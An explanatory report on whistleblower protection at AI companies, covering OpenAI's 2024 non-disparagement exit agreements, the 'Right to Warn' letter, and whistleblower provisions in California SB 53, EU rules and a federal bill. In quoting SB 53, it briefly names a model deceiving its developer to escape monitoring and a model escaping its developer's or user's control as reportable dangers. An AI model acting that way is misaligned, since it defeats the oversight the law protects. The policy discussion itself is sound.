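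An office like this could help enforce export controls or an international agreement as well as domestic law. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes among six ways for countries to check one another's compliance. These programmes need no new technology, unlike some of the alternatives, such as new security features in chips. But Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how effective they are, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

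Whether an award would cover a whistleblower's expected cost depends heavily on the size of the fine. Thirty per cent of a $1 million fine is $300,000, less than half the expected cost to the invented engineer with $2 million of equity, even if she were certain to receive it immediately. With a 20 per cent chance of an award and the same four-year wait, the fine would have to exceed $13 million for a 30 per cent share to cover her expected cost.

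The government also has to collect money in a case before it pays a whistleblower. In September 2025 the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had identified key witnesses and saved its staff considerable time, but it paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money.

An award calculated as a share of a fine can be paid only if someone has broken a rule. An employee who reveals that her company lied to a regulator about a required test could receive one, but a tester who found that a model could help make a biological weapon would get nothing if no rule barred the company from releasing the model.

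## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. The threat applied whether or not they had anything to report. The engineer in the earlier calculation, by contrast, risked losing shares she had not yet earned.

### What departing staff had to sign

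The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on the news site Vox on 17 May. The agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars. Staff often expected to earn more from equity than from their salaries.

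Five days later Vox published some of the documents. In a separation letter, OpenAI told employees that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested "units", the company's form of shares. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over past events, but this one also contained the ban on criticism.

The real deadline could be much shorter. In two cases Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study it, a representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and learned that not signing could affect their equity.

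Most former employees gave in, according to Vox. One who refused and consulted a lawyer received new paperwork with a different threat. If he didn't sign, he couldn't take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales a private company arranges so that staff can turn their shares into cash. OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded, so he would have kept his equity without being able to sell it.

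The agreement's legal force was doubtful. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI offered only equity the employee had already earned. But under the incorporation documents of the company that handled the equity, former employees would lose their units if they didn't sign a release within 60 days, so OpenAI could have argued that the equity had always been conditional on signing. The same documents let OpenAI cancel the units of anyone it dismissed and decide who could join a tender offer. An employee with a week to decide had little chance of working out how a court would rule.

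### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He later told the *New York Times* that in 2023 he urged Sam Altman, the chief executive, to "pivot to safety", and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed. In Hirschman's terms, he tried voice first and then chose exit, resigning in April 2024. In a public statement, reproduced that June in the commentary *OpenAI #8*, he said that he and his wife had decided his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He said he told OpenAI that he couldn't sign the exit agreement because he thought the policy was unethical, and that the company accepted his decision.

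Refusing gave him only part of that freedom, because he still had confidentiality obligations from when he joined. He wrote on the online forum LessWrong that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say.

That discussion began when simeon_c, another user, suggested that donors might repay some of what Kokotajlo had lost. Kokotajlo replied, without giving a dollar amount, that the equity was hard to value but would probably have been at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. TIME's article *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at approximately $2 million and other accounts put it at $1.7 million, but the origin of both figures is unclear. Since $1.7 million is 85 per cent of $2 million, the higher figure may be the family's total wealth mistaken for the equity, or it may be the lower figure rounded up. OpenAI's shares had no public price, so even a careful estimate would depend on the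 price in a particular tender offer.

OpenAI restored Kokotajlo's equity after the publicity, according to his lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, whom *OpenAI #8* cites. Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on this when he refused to sign.

### OpenAI's apology

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, even from people who refused to sign. He also said that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

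The documents make this account harder to accept. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. A signature doesn't prove that someone read every clause, particularly in long corporate documents. But when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI didn't answer directly.

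OpenAI may well have been telling the truth when it said it had never cancelled anyone's equity. The threat was enough to make most people sign, so it may never have needed to carry it out. Altman's promise also did not rule out excluding people from tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change. But in at least two tender offers, according to a CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI #8*, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

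On 22 May OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork. It said it would also release former employees from existing clauses, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

In some of the emails that followed, OpenAI told former staff that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release because intentions can change. In others, it released the recipient from the ban on criticism. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who had gone on to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, pointed out that her agreement required both sides to sign any change. She wasn't sure what an informal email could achieve.

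Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email that released him from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on revealing that the agreement existed, so he didn't think he could tell anyone he had been released. He asked the company for permission to mention it, and the company agreed. *OpenAI Fallout*, a LessWrong post, raised the suspicion that OpenAI had released only some people and that the others couldn't say they had been left out. Piper thought this unlikely. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them.

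### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, four current employees and seven former. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

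The letter disclosed no particular wrong. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public doesn't, and they have a financial interest in avoiding oversight.
2. They have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with anyone else.
3. Until governments oversee them effectively, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold them to account.
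4. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help enough, because they concentrate on illegal activity and many of the risks aren't yet regulated.
5. Broad confidentiality agreements stop staff from going to the public, so they can complain only to the company that may be causing the problem.

The fourth step is largely right about California, where OpenAI is based, but less accurate about Illinois and Britain, where the law can protect reports of some dangers that aren't illegal. The fifth step would be true even if OpenAI had never used non-disparagement clauses, because an NDA alone can keep an employee's evidence from the public.

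The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- **No ban on criticism.** The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other benefits already earned.
- **An anonymous channel.** Current and former staff will be able to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation, through a process whose anonymity they can verify.
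- **A culture of open criticism.** Staff may raise concerns about risk with the same bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
- **No retaliation as a last resort.** The company will not retaliate against someone who publicly shares confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

It is somewhat inconsistent for the signatories to ask for voluntary promises from companies they don't trust to share information voluntarily. But outsiders can check some promises more easily than others. A former employee can show a journalist whether her exit papers still ban criticism, whereas almost nobody outside the company can check how well it tested a model. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, raised this problem with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published safety rules. He praised the framework but said that an employee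 who found the company breaking it could turn only to the company itself.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment.

### Confidential information and trust

The fourth principle was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported some form of whistleblower protection but thought the letter would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they personally judged it right. He warned that a frontier developer's confidential information could itself be dangerous, even if the person who released it had good intentions.

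He also worried about trust inside the companies. In his experience, staff had always been free to discuss the risks of AI in public, with their leaders' support, provided they didn't share confidential information. If safety researchers claimed a right to share that information too, he thought product teams would stop inviting them to meetings.

Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, replied that colleagues had sought her views on launches even though she might delay them, because they didn't want to launch something with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. Her reply shows that people with a reputation for objecting aren't always shut out. But she was describing objections made inside the company, and colleagues who welcome those may still fear that someone will leak what was said in a meeting to the press.

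The letter partly anticipates Achiam's complaint. Its signatories accept that people who report risks should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they want staff to remain free to go to the public. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who both signed, explained afterwards that the aim was to get companies to create such a process. A company that faced no consequences for failing to create one might never do it.

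This answers the charge that staff could disclose anything at any time, but the letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and the employee and the company are likely to disagree. The fourth principle doesn't repeat the third's protection for trade secrets. It also doesn't rule out particular kinds of information, such as instructions for misusing a model, that an employee might sincerely think the public needed to see.

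*OpenAI #8* supports the first three principles and rejects the fourth as written, though it denies that the fourth would give employees unlimited freedom to disclose secrets. It proposes treating firing, loss of equity and lawsuits separately. A company could reasonably stop trusting someone who had published its secrets, but it could still promise not to sue or blacklist someone who had raised a genuine alarm. This seems a better compromise than full immunity, because employees would still have some reason to be careful but would not face ruin.

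### The complaint to the SEC and the questions from Congress

Anonymous whistleblowers also challenged OpenAI's agreements under existing law, filing a complaint with the SEC in June 2024 and sending a letter to its chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could penalise staff for talking to federal regulators. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids such penalties where securities law is concerned. The complaint was therefore narrower than the "Right to Warn" letter. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) calls the contracts illegal, but Stephen Kohn represented the whistleblowers, so this is one side's view.

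OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, as Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports. The company also said that in May it had voided non-disparagement provisions for "all current and former employees", though its statement that month had made an exception for mutual agreements.

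On 22 July, five U.S. senators sent Altman twelve questions about safety and employment practices. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI wouldn't enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to commit to removing any other term that could penalise critics, such as the power to keep them out of tender offers. Kwon replied on 31 July. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports he promised not to enforce the agreements. On the other terms, he repeated that the company had never cancelled vested equity, but didn't say whether it would give up its power over tender offers.

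On 1 August, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked to see the revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. If employees thought they needed permission, the company would have learned who was planning to report it. Later that month, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked about OpenAI's employee handbook and its internal "Integrity Line" for raising concerns, according to the law firm Orrick (2024).

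Kohn said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* couldn't establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. No result seems to have become public by October 2026. The SEC may have found nothing wrong, decided that OpenAI had already fixed the problem, or never investigated, so its silence is weak evidence about whether the agreements were legal. OpenAI made its main changes in May 2024, before the complaint, which suggests that Vox's reporting and staff anger influenced them more than regulators did.

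### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in 2024 that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, that their routine use conflicted with its mission, and that it had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed one could now say so, though Anthropic would still honour its obligations under mutual agreements.

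According to *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months and received cash for signing an agreement that included a concealed non-disparagement clause. Anthropic did not threaten to withhold pay he had already earned, and he had no equity to lose. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing the money. Anthropic released him when he asked.

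An employee who turned down Anthropic's offer went without extra money, while one who turned down OpenAI's risked losing what might be most of her wealth. Anthropic's offer was an ordinary severance deal, and accepting it is much easier to defend as a free choice.

Yet concealment misled outsiders in both cases. When Nanda signed the "Right to Warn" letter, he was apparently still under the Anthropic agreement, and he said he had no specific criticism of his current or former employers. He may well have meant it, but readers couldn't have known that he had promised not to criticise one of those employers.

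### Why former staff kept quiet

OpenAI's agreement made it impossible to interpret a former employee's silence. She might have had no complaints, or she might have been protecting her shares, and the ban on mentioning the agreement kept her from saying which. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, another LessWrong post, borrowed an idea from internet companies that feared secret government demands for customers' data. Such a company would publish a statement that it had never received such a demand, and would delete the statement if it did. Similarly, former staff with no non-disparagement agreement could say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more informative.

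The post claims that OpenAI stopped hundreds of former employees from criticising it. Hundreds may have signed the non-disparagement clause, but nobody knows how many of them would have criticised the company without it. Some may not have noticed the clause, and other former employees never had to sign it.

Barnes had signed, but her account suggests that the contract was not the only deterrent to criticism. She said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed the clause couldn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. Signing probably influenced her somewhat, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who kept her word. She thought that confidentiality agreements were a bigger obstacle, since they covered anything she had observed inside the company. She also mentioned informal penalties, such as a company becoming less keen to collaborate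 on research or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. Researchers, she added, generally wanted to remain neutral experts.

One person's explanation can't be generalised to everyone who left, and people don't always know why they kept quiet. The release of May 2024 was an imperfect test of whether fear for their equity alone had kept former staff silent. Some criticised OpenAI in the following weeks, but Piper said that the overwhelming majority of people who received a release email made no immediate public comment. They may have had nothing to add, or may have distrusted the release. Their confidentiality agreements also remained in force.

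## Whistleblower rules for staff at frontier AI developers

The "Right to Warn" signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared involved legal conduct. California partly addressed this complaint with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Most of the law covers what developers must publish and report to the state. A shorter part, which adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code, protects some of their employees.

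Much of the writing about SB 53 describes earlier drafts, so the details below come from the enacted text, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

### Whom SB 53 covers

A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The rule against retaliation applies to both, but only large developers must set up an anonymous reporting channel.

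Developers don't always publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders can't be sure which companies qualify. In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. But San Francisco Public Press, a local news site, described Anthropic as a large firm subject to the law. The computing threshold stays the same while companies train bigger models, so the January count is probably too low by now.

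The strongest protection is for a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and the theft of model weights if it causes injury or damages property. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if it does so in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely and outside a test designed to provoke the behavior.

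LawAI points out that this definition could include a large share of a company's staff or very few of them. An information security engineer is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of model weights, but a court could decide that the legislature meant only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer outside that team would have to report before knowing whether the law protects them. A company might also influence who is covered through the way it writes job descriptions.

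The definition doesn't cover contractors, whom developers often hire to test models, or the staff of outside organisations that evaluate models. It also doesn't mention former employees.

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, still protects employees who aren't "covered" when they report lawbreaking. SB 53 makes that statute more useful by making several failures illegal. Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

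If a large developer's framework promises a test and the company skips it, any employee who learns of this can report a violation. This, like the compromise that Bullock and Arnold advised against, gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. SB 53 reduces the problem by also protecting covered employees who report a danger that breaks no rule.

### Which dangers they can report

A covered employee can make a report if she has reasonable cause to believe either that her company has violated the transparency part of SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk has resulted in a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

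A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
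- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The model doesn't have to exceed the 10²⁶ threshold itself, because the Labor Code sections refer to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes.

SB 53's section on retaliation covers reports of risks and doesn't require an injury, so it can protect workers before harm has happened. San Francisco Public Press compared the law with whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways and concluded that it protects workers only after harm. The article seems to have treated the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm, as a list of what staff may report. That list helps to define who is covered and what companies must report themselves.

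The thresholds are still an obstacle, though an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a risk meets them. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for transparency, overstated the problem when she told the site that an employee would need a crystal ball to show how much damage a risk would cause. But LawAI worries that staff will hesitate because the harm from a new model is so hard to calculate. On its reading, a danger to 49 people wouldn't qualify, and one that could kill hundreds of people in separate incidents might not either. A model that helps a human criminal carry out a cyberattack also falls outside the definition, however large the attack.

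### Who can receive the report

A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The last category is narrower than the equivalent in section 1102.5, which includes any employee with that authority. A company lawyer with no responsibility for safety incidents might not count.

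The law does not protect staff who take their concerns to journalists or the public, even when the danger is imminent, because neither is on its list of protected recipients. Some press accounts say it does, perhaps because a separate provision lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

LawAI adds that "federal authority" is undefined and may not include members of Congress. The Office of Emergency Services isn't on the list, though an employee can report a violation there under section 1102.5.

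It is unclear what a report about a danger that breaks no law would achieve. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The Attorney General can pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, after considering any risk to trade secrets and security. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these reports, so a competitor can't use it to obtain them. From January 2027 the Attorney General must also send the legislature an anonymised summary each year, which may give the first official evidence of how often staff use the law.

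### Contracts, the anonymous channel and remedies

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing any contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. It separately forbids contracts that would prevent her from making disclosures that section 1102.5 protects. An NDA could therefore no longer stop a safety researcher from going to the Attorney General, though it could still stop her from going to a newspaper. The law doesn't ban non-disparagement agreements in general, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's would violate it only to the extent that the agreement prevented protected reports.

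The law's wording may also be weaker than the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to "impede" a report. A company could argue that a vague NDA doesn't prevent anyone from reporting, even if it frightens some people. The law partly addresses this by requiring developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year.

A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous channel for reporting what they believe in good faith to be a catastrophic danger or a violation. It must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a given report. A rule like this might have helped Boisjoly and Ebeling at Morton Thiokol, whose warnings reached only a few levels above them.

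LawAI found several weaknesses in the channel. The law requires a "reasonable" process without saying what that means, so the company's own lawyers could run it. Companies may be able to work out who made a report, especially if few people can use the channel, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but if the company identifies and fires her, she has a claim under SB 53 only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief.

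If a dispute reaches court, the employee benefits from the two-stage test used in Lawson v. PPG. SB 53 doesn't include the 90-day presumption that helps employees in some other California cases.

A judge can order temporary relief early in a case if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider how the case might deter other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. Early relief could be worth more to an engineer with unvested shares than damages several years later, because she might keep her job and continue vesting.

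The court can also award legal fees to an employee who wins. A large developer that fails to publish its framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, but LawAI notes that the civil penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000. The statute doesn't settle whether a whistleblower can recover lost equity. One clause says that a loss in the value of equity doesn't count as property damage. San Francisco Public Press thought this ruled out recovery, but in context the clause concerns the $1 billion threshold, and stops someone from arguing that a model was catastrophic because it caused a share price to fall.

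### The amendments of September 2025

Earlier versions of the bill covered many more people. In July it protected contractors as well as employees of large developers, according to a committee analysis from the California Legislature (2025). San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts also included board members and corporate officers, and that amendments between 2 and 5 September replaced these categories with the present definition. The governor's expert group had recommended broader coverage, and SB 1047, an earlier AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have provided it.

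Nobody has established who asked for the change. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he couldn't recall the details, and his office wouldn't name the people involved. The office acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which later supported the law. This doesn't show that either organisation proposed the amendments.

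The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, backed an early draft but called the narrower definition "concerning". Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praised the law for protecting internal reports and requiring that staff be told about their rights, but thought it fell short overall.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended a narrow law. He told San Francisco Public Press that the more people a law protects, the more of them might use it unfairly against their employers. He also took seriously the companies' worries about trade secrets and bad publicity. LawAI criticizes the definition but sees one advantage in it, because people whose job is to manage these risks will probably make better-informed reports.

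The Hamburg experiment gives some support to the argument about misuse, because people who expected to lose their jobs made many false reports once any report protected them. But SB 53 protects only reports with reasonable cause, and an employer can still prove that it had another reason for a dismissal. The trade secrets argument is weaker. Under the law, reports already go only to government and to people inside the company, and they stay out of public records. Excluding contractors adds little to that secrecy and may leave out the person who ran the test.

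### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the existing Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. Besides employees, the directive also protects contractors and, as LawAI notes, family members. Protecting family members could matter because couples in the industry often both work for AI companies.

The directive protects reports of breaches, so reporting a serious danger isn't protected unless it involves a breach. The AI Act makes this limit less important by giving developers broad duties. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. An employee who reasonably thinks that her company released a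 dangerous model without adequate precautions can often report this as a breach. She can also report a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely to.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office afterwards. For the channel's first eight months, however, people who used it couldn't be sure that the directive would protect them.

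The directive also depends on each member state's employment law. An engineer in a company's Dublin office can rely on it, but her colleague in San Francisco probably can't, even if both work on the same model and report concerns to the AI Office.

### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and has no staff protections of its own. San Francisco Public Press reports that the state will rely on its existing whistleblower statute, which covers anyone who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI considers this general statute broader than California's AI-specific rules in two respects: it covers contractors, and danger to a single person can be enough.

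Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. The state's general Whistleblower Act already protects good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger, so employees there depend less than Californians do on any protections a frontier AI law adds.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law could give staff in every state the same protection. In May 2025, Chuck Grassley and five other senators, evenly split between the two parties, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the US Congress as S.1792. The House version is H.R.3460.

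The bill has no computing threshold and would apply to almost any business that pays someone for work. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors.

An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An employee who finds model weights on a poorly protected server could report this without showing that anyone had broken a law or stolen anything.

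An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law related to AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second part applies even if the danger breaks no law, and it doesn't require 50 deaths or one of three kinds of disaster.

The bill protects a person who reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. It also protects her if she tells a supervisor or someone else at the company who she reasonably believes can address the problem. Like California's law, it doesn't protect her if she tells a journalist.

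Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department hadn't decided it within 180 days. The bill uses the "contributing factor" test. An employee who wins would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill offers no reward for a successful tip.

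Employees may have much less time to act than the six years or more that the bill allows for a court case. They have to complain to the Labor Department first, and the bill borrows the procedure for those complaints from an aviation law that normally allows only 90 days to file.

No contract could waive these rights, including an agreement to go to arbitration first, so an employer couldn't use an NDA to defeat a claim. But the bill doesn't forbid intimidating NDAs, so it does less than SB 53 or Rule 21F-17 to help people who are too afraid to come forward.

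### Gaps that supporters of the bill find

The most detailed criticism comes from two organisations that want the bill to pass, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which no other federal whistleblower law uses. They think an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. They also think a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

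The bill softens this by requiring only a reasonable belief that there was such a failure. Protecting a company that has dealt with a problem properly also has some merit. But an employee who tells her manager about a danger on the day she discovers it is reporting something the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond to. Read literally, the bill might protect only her second complaint, even though the first is usually the most likely to get the problem fixed quietly. Removing the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would solve this.

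They also found that the bill leaves out some of the people best placed to see a danger. For example, a researcher at an independent organisation that tests models for a developer isn't the developer's employee. Her own employer couldn't punish her for a protected report, but the developer could deny her further access to its models. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

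The bill covers breaches of federal law but not state law, so it wouldn't protect someone merely for reporting that her company had broken SB 53. She would also have to show a breach of federal law, a security lapse or a poor response to a substantial danger.

The bill's financial remedies may not suit AI staff either. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median Anthropic engineer's pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If back pay excludes equity, doubling it would give the engineer between 86 and 112 per cent of her former total pay. That would roughly replace what she lost while out of work, but would not compensate her for shares due to vest later. A court might include equity, but Gitau and colleagues describe the case law as unsettled and want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

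Their other proposals include:

- a presumption of retaliation if the company punishes someone within 90 days of a report;
- court orders that protect an employee while her case continues;
- protection for staff whose visas depend on their employer;
- fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the problem of proving retaliation with the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, not for her concerns. She denies the accusation. A 90-day presumption of retaliation wouldn't settle who is right, but OpenAI would have to rebut it if her objection counted as a protected report.

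Gitau and colleagues also propose protecting people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Such protection would be unusual for private employees in the United States. Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented in the country, but federal law protected the air marshal Robert MacLean after he told a reporter about cancelled missions.

### Its prospects in Congress

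In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may not matter much to the bill, since it has sponsors from both parties.

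### Whether federal law could displace state protections

Congress has also considered overriding (pre-empting) state AI laws. In June 2026 the representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would block, for three years unless Congress renewed the ban, state laws on how developers build AI models. It would exempt some laws, including general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights statutes. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office expected the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to become federal matters. New duties in a companion bill, the FRONTIER Act, could replace those state laws.

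The accounts of these proposals don't mention staff protections, so their effect on those protections would depend on the final wording and how courts interpret it. Section 1102.5 and the general whistleblower statutes of New York and Illinois would probably survive, because they apply to every industry and don't regulate how anyone builds a model. SB 53's protections are more vulnerable because they apply only to frontier developers, and the act states that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

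Even if a court left the Labor Code sections in force, they could protect fewer disclosures. If California could no longer require a developer to follow its own safety framework, ignoring the framework would no longer violate state law, and employees who reported it would not be protected on that ground. Staff could still rely on section 1102.5 to report breaches of any federal duties that replaced the state's. They would lose the most protection if a federal law removed California's duties without creating equivalent ones.

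That may now be less likely. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such an order can lead to lawsuits and threats to state funding, but it doesn't repeal state statutes. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no pre-emption clause.

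### The tester's report under the AI-specific laws

The general laws gave little protection to the California tester when she reported that her company's model, though lawful, could help someone make a biological weapon. The table shows how the newer rules would apply to her if her company qualifies as a frontier developer and she reasonably believes the danger is real.

| | SB 53 | EU rules, if she works in the EU | Federal bill, if it passed |
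|---|---|---|---|
| **She tells her manager** | Protected | Protected if she has grounds to suspect a breach | Protected once she reasonably thinks the company has failed to respond |
| **She tells the government** | Protected if she tells the Attorney General or a federal authority | Same, including reports to the AI Office | Same, including reports to Congress |
| **She tells a journalist** | Not protected | Protected on strict conditions | Not protected |
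| **She is a contractor** | Not protected | Same as an employee | Same as an employee |

Under SB 53 she is almost certainly a covered employee, because she tests models for dangerous capabilities. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes help with a biological weapon, and such a weapon could easily kill more than 50 people. Her employer's best argument would be that the model only repeated information available elsewhere. Her case would be much stronger if her test had compared the model's answers with what a person could find online.

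Her company may still have broken the law. If it is a large developer, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. If it left out her result, or released the model against its own framework, she could report a violation, and so could a colleague who wasn't a covered employee.

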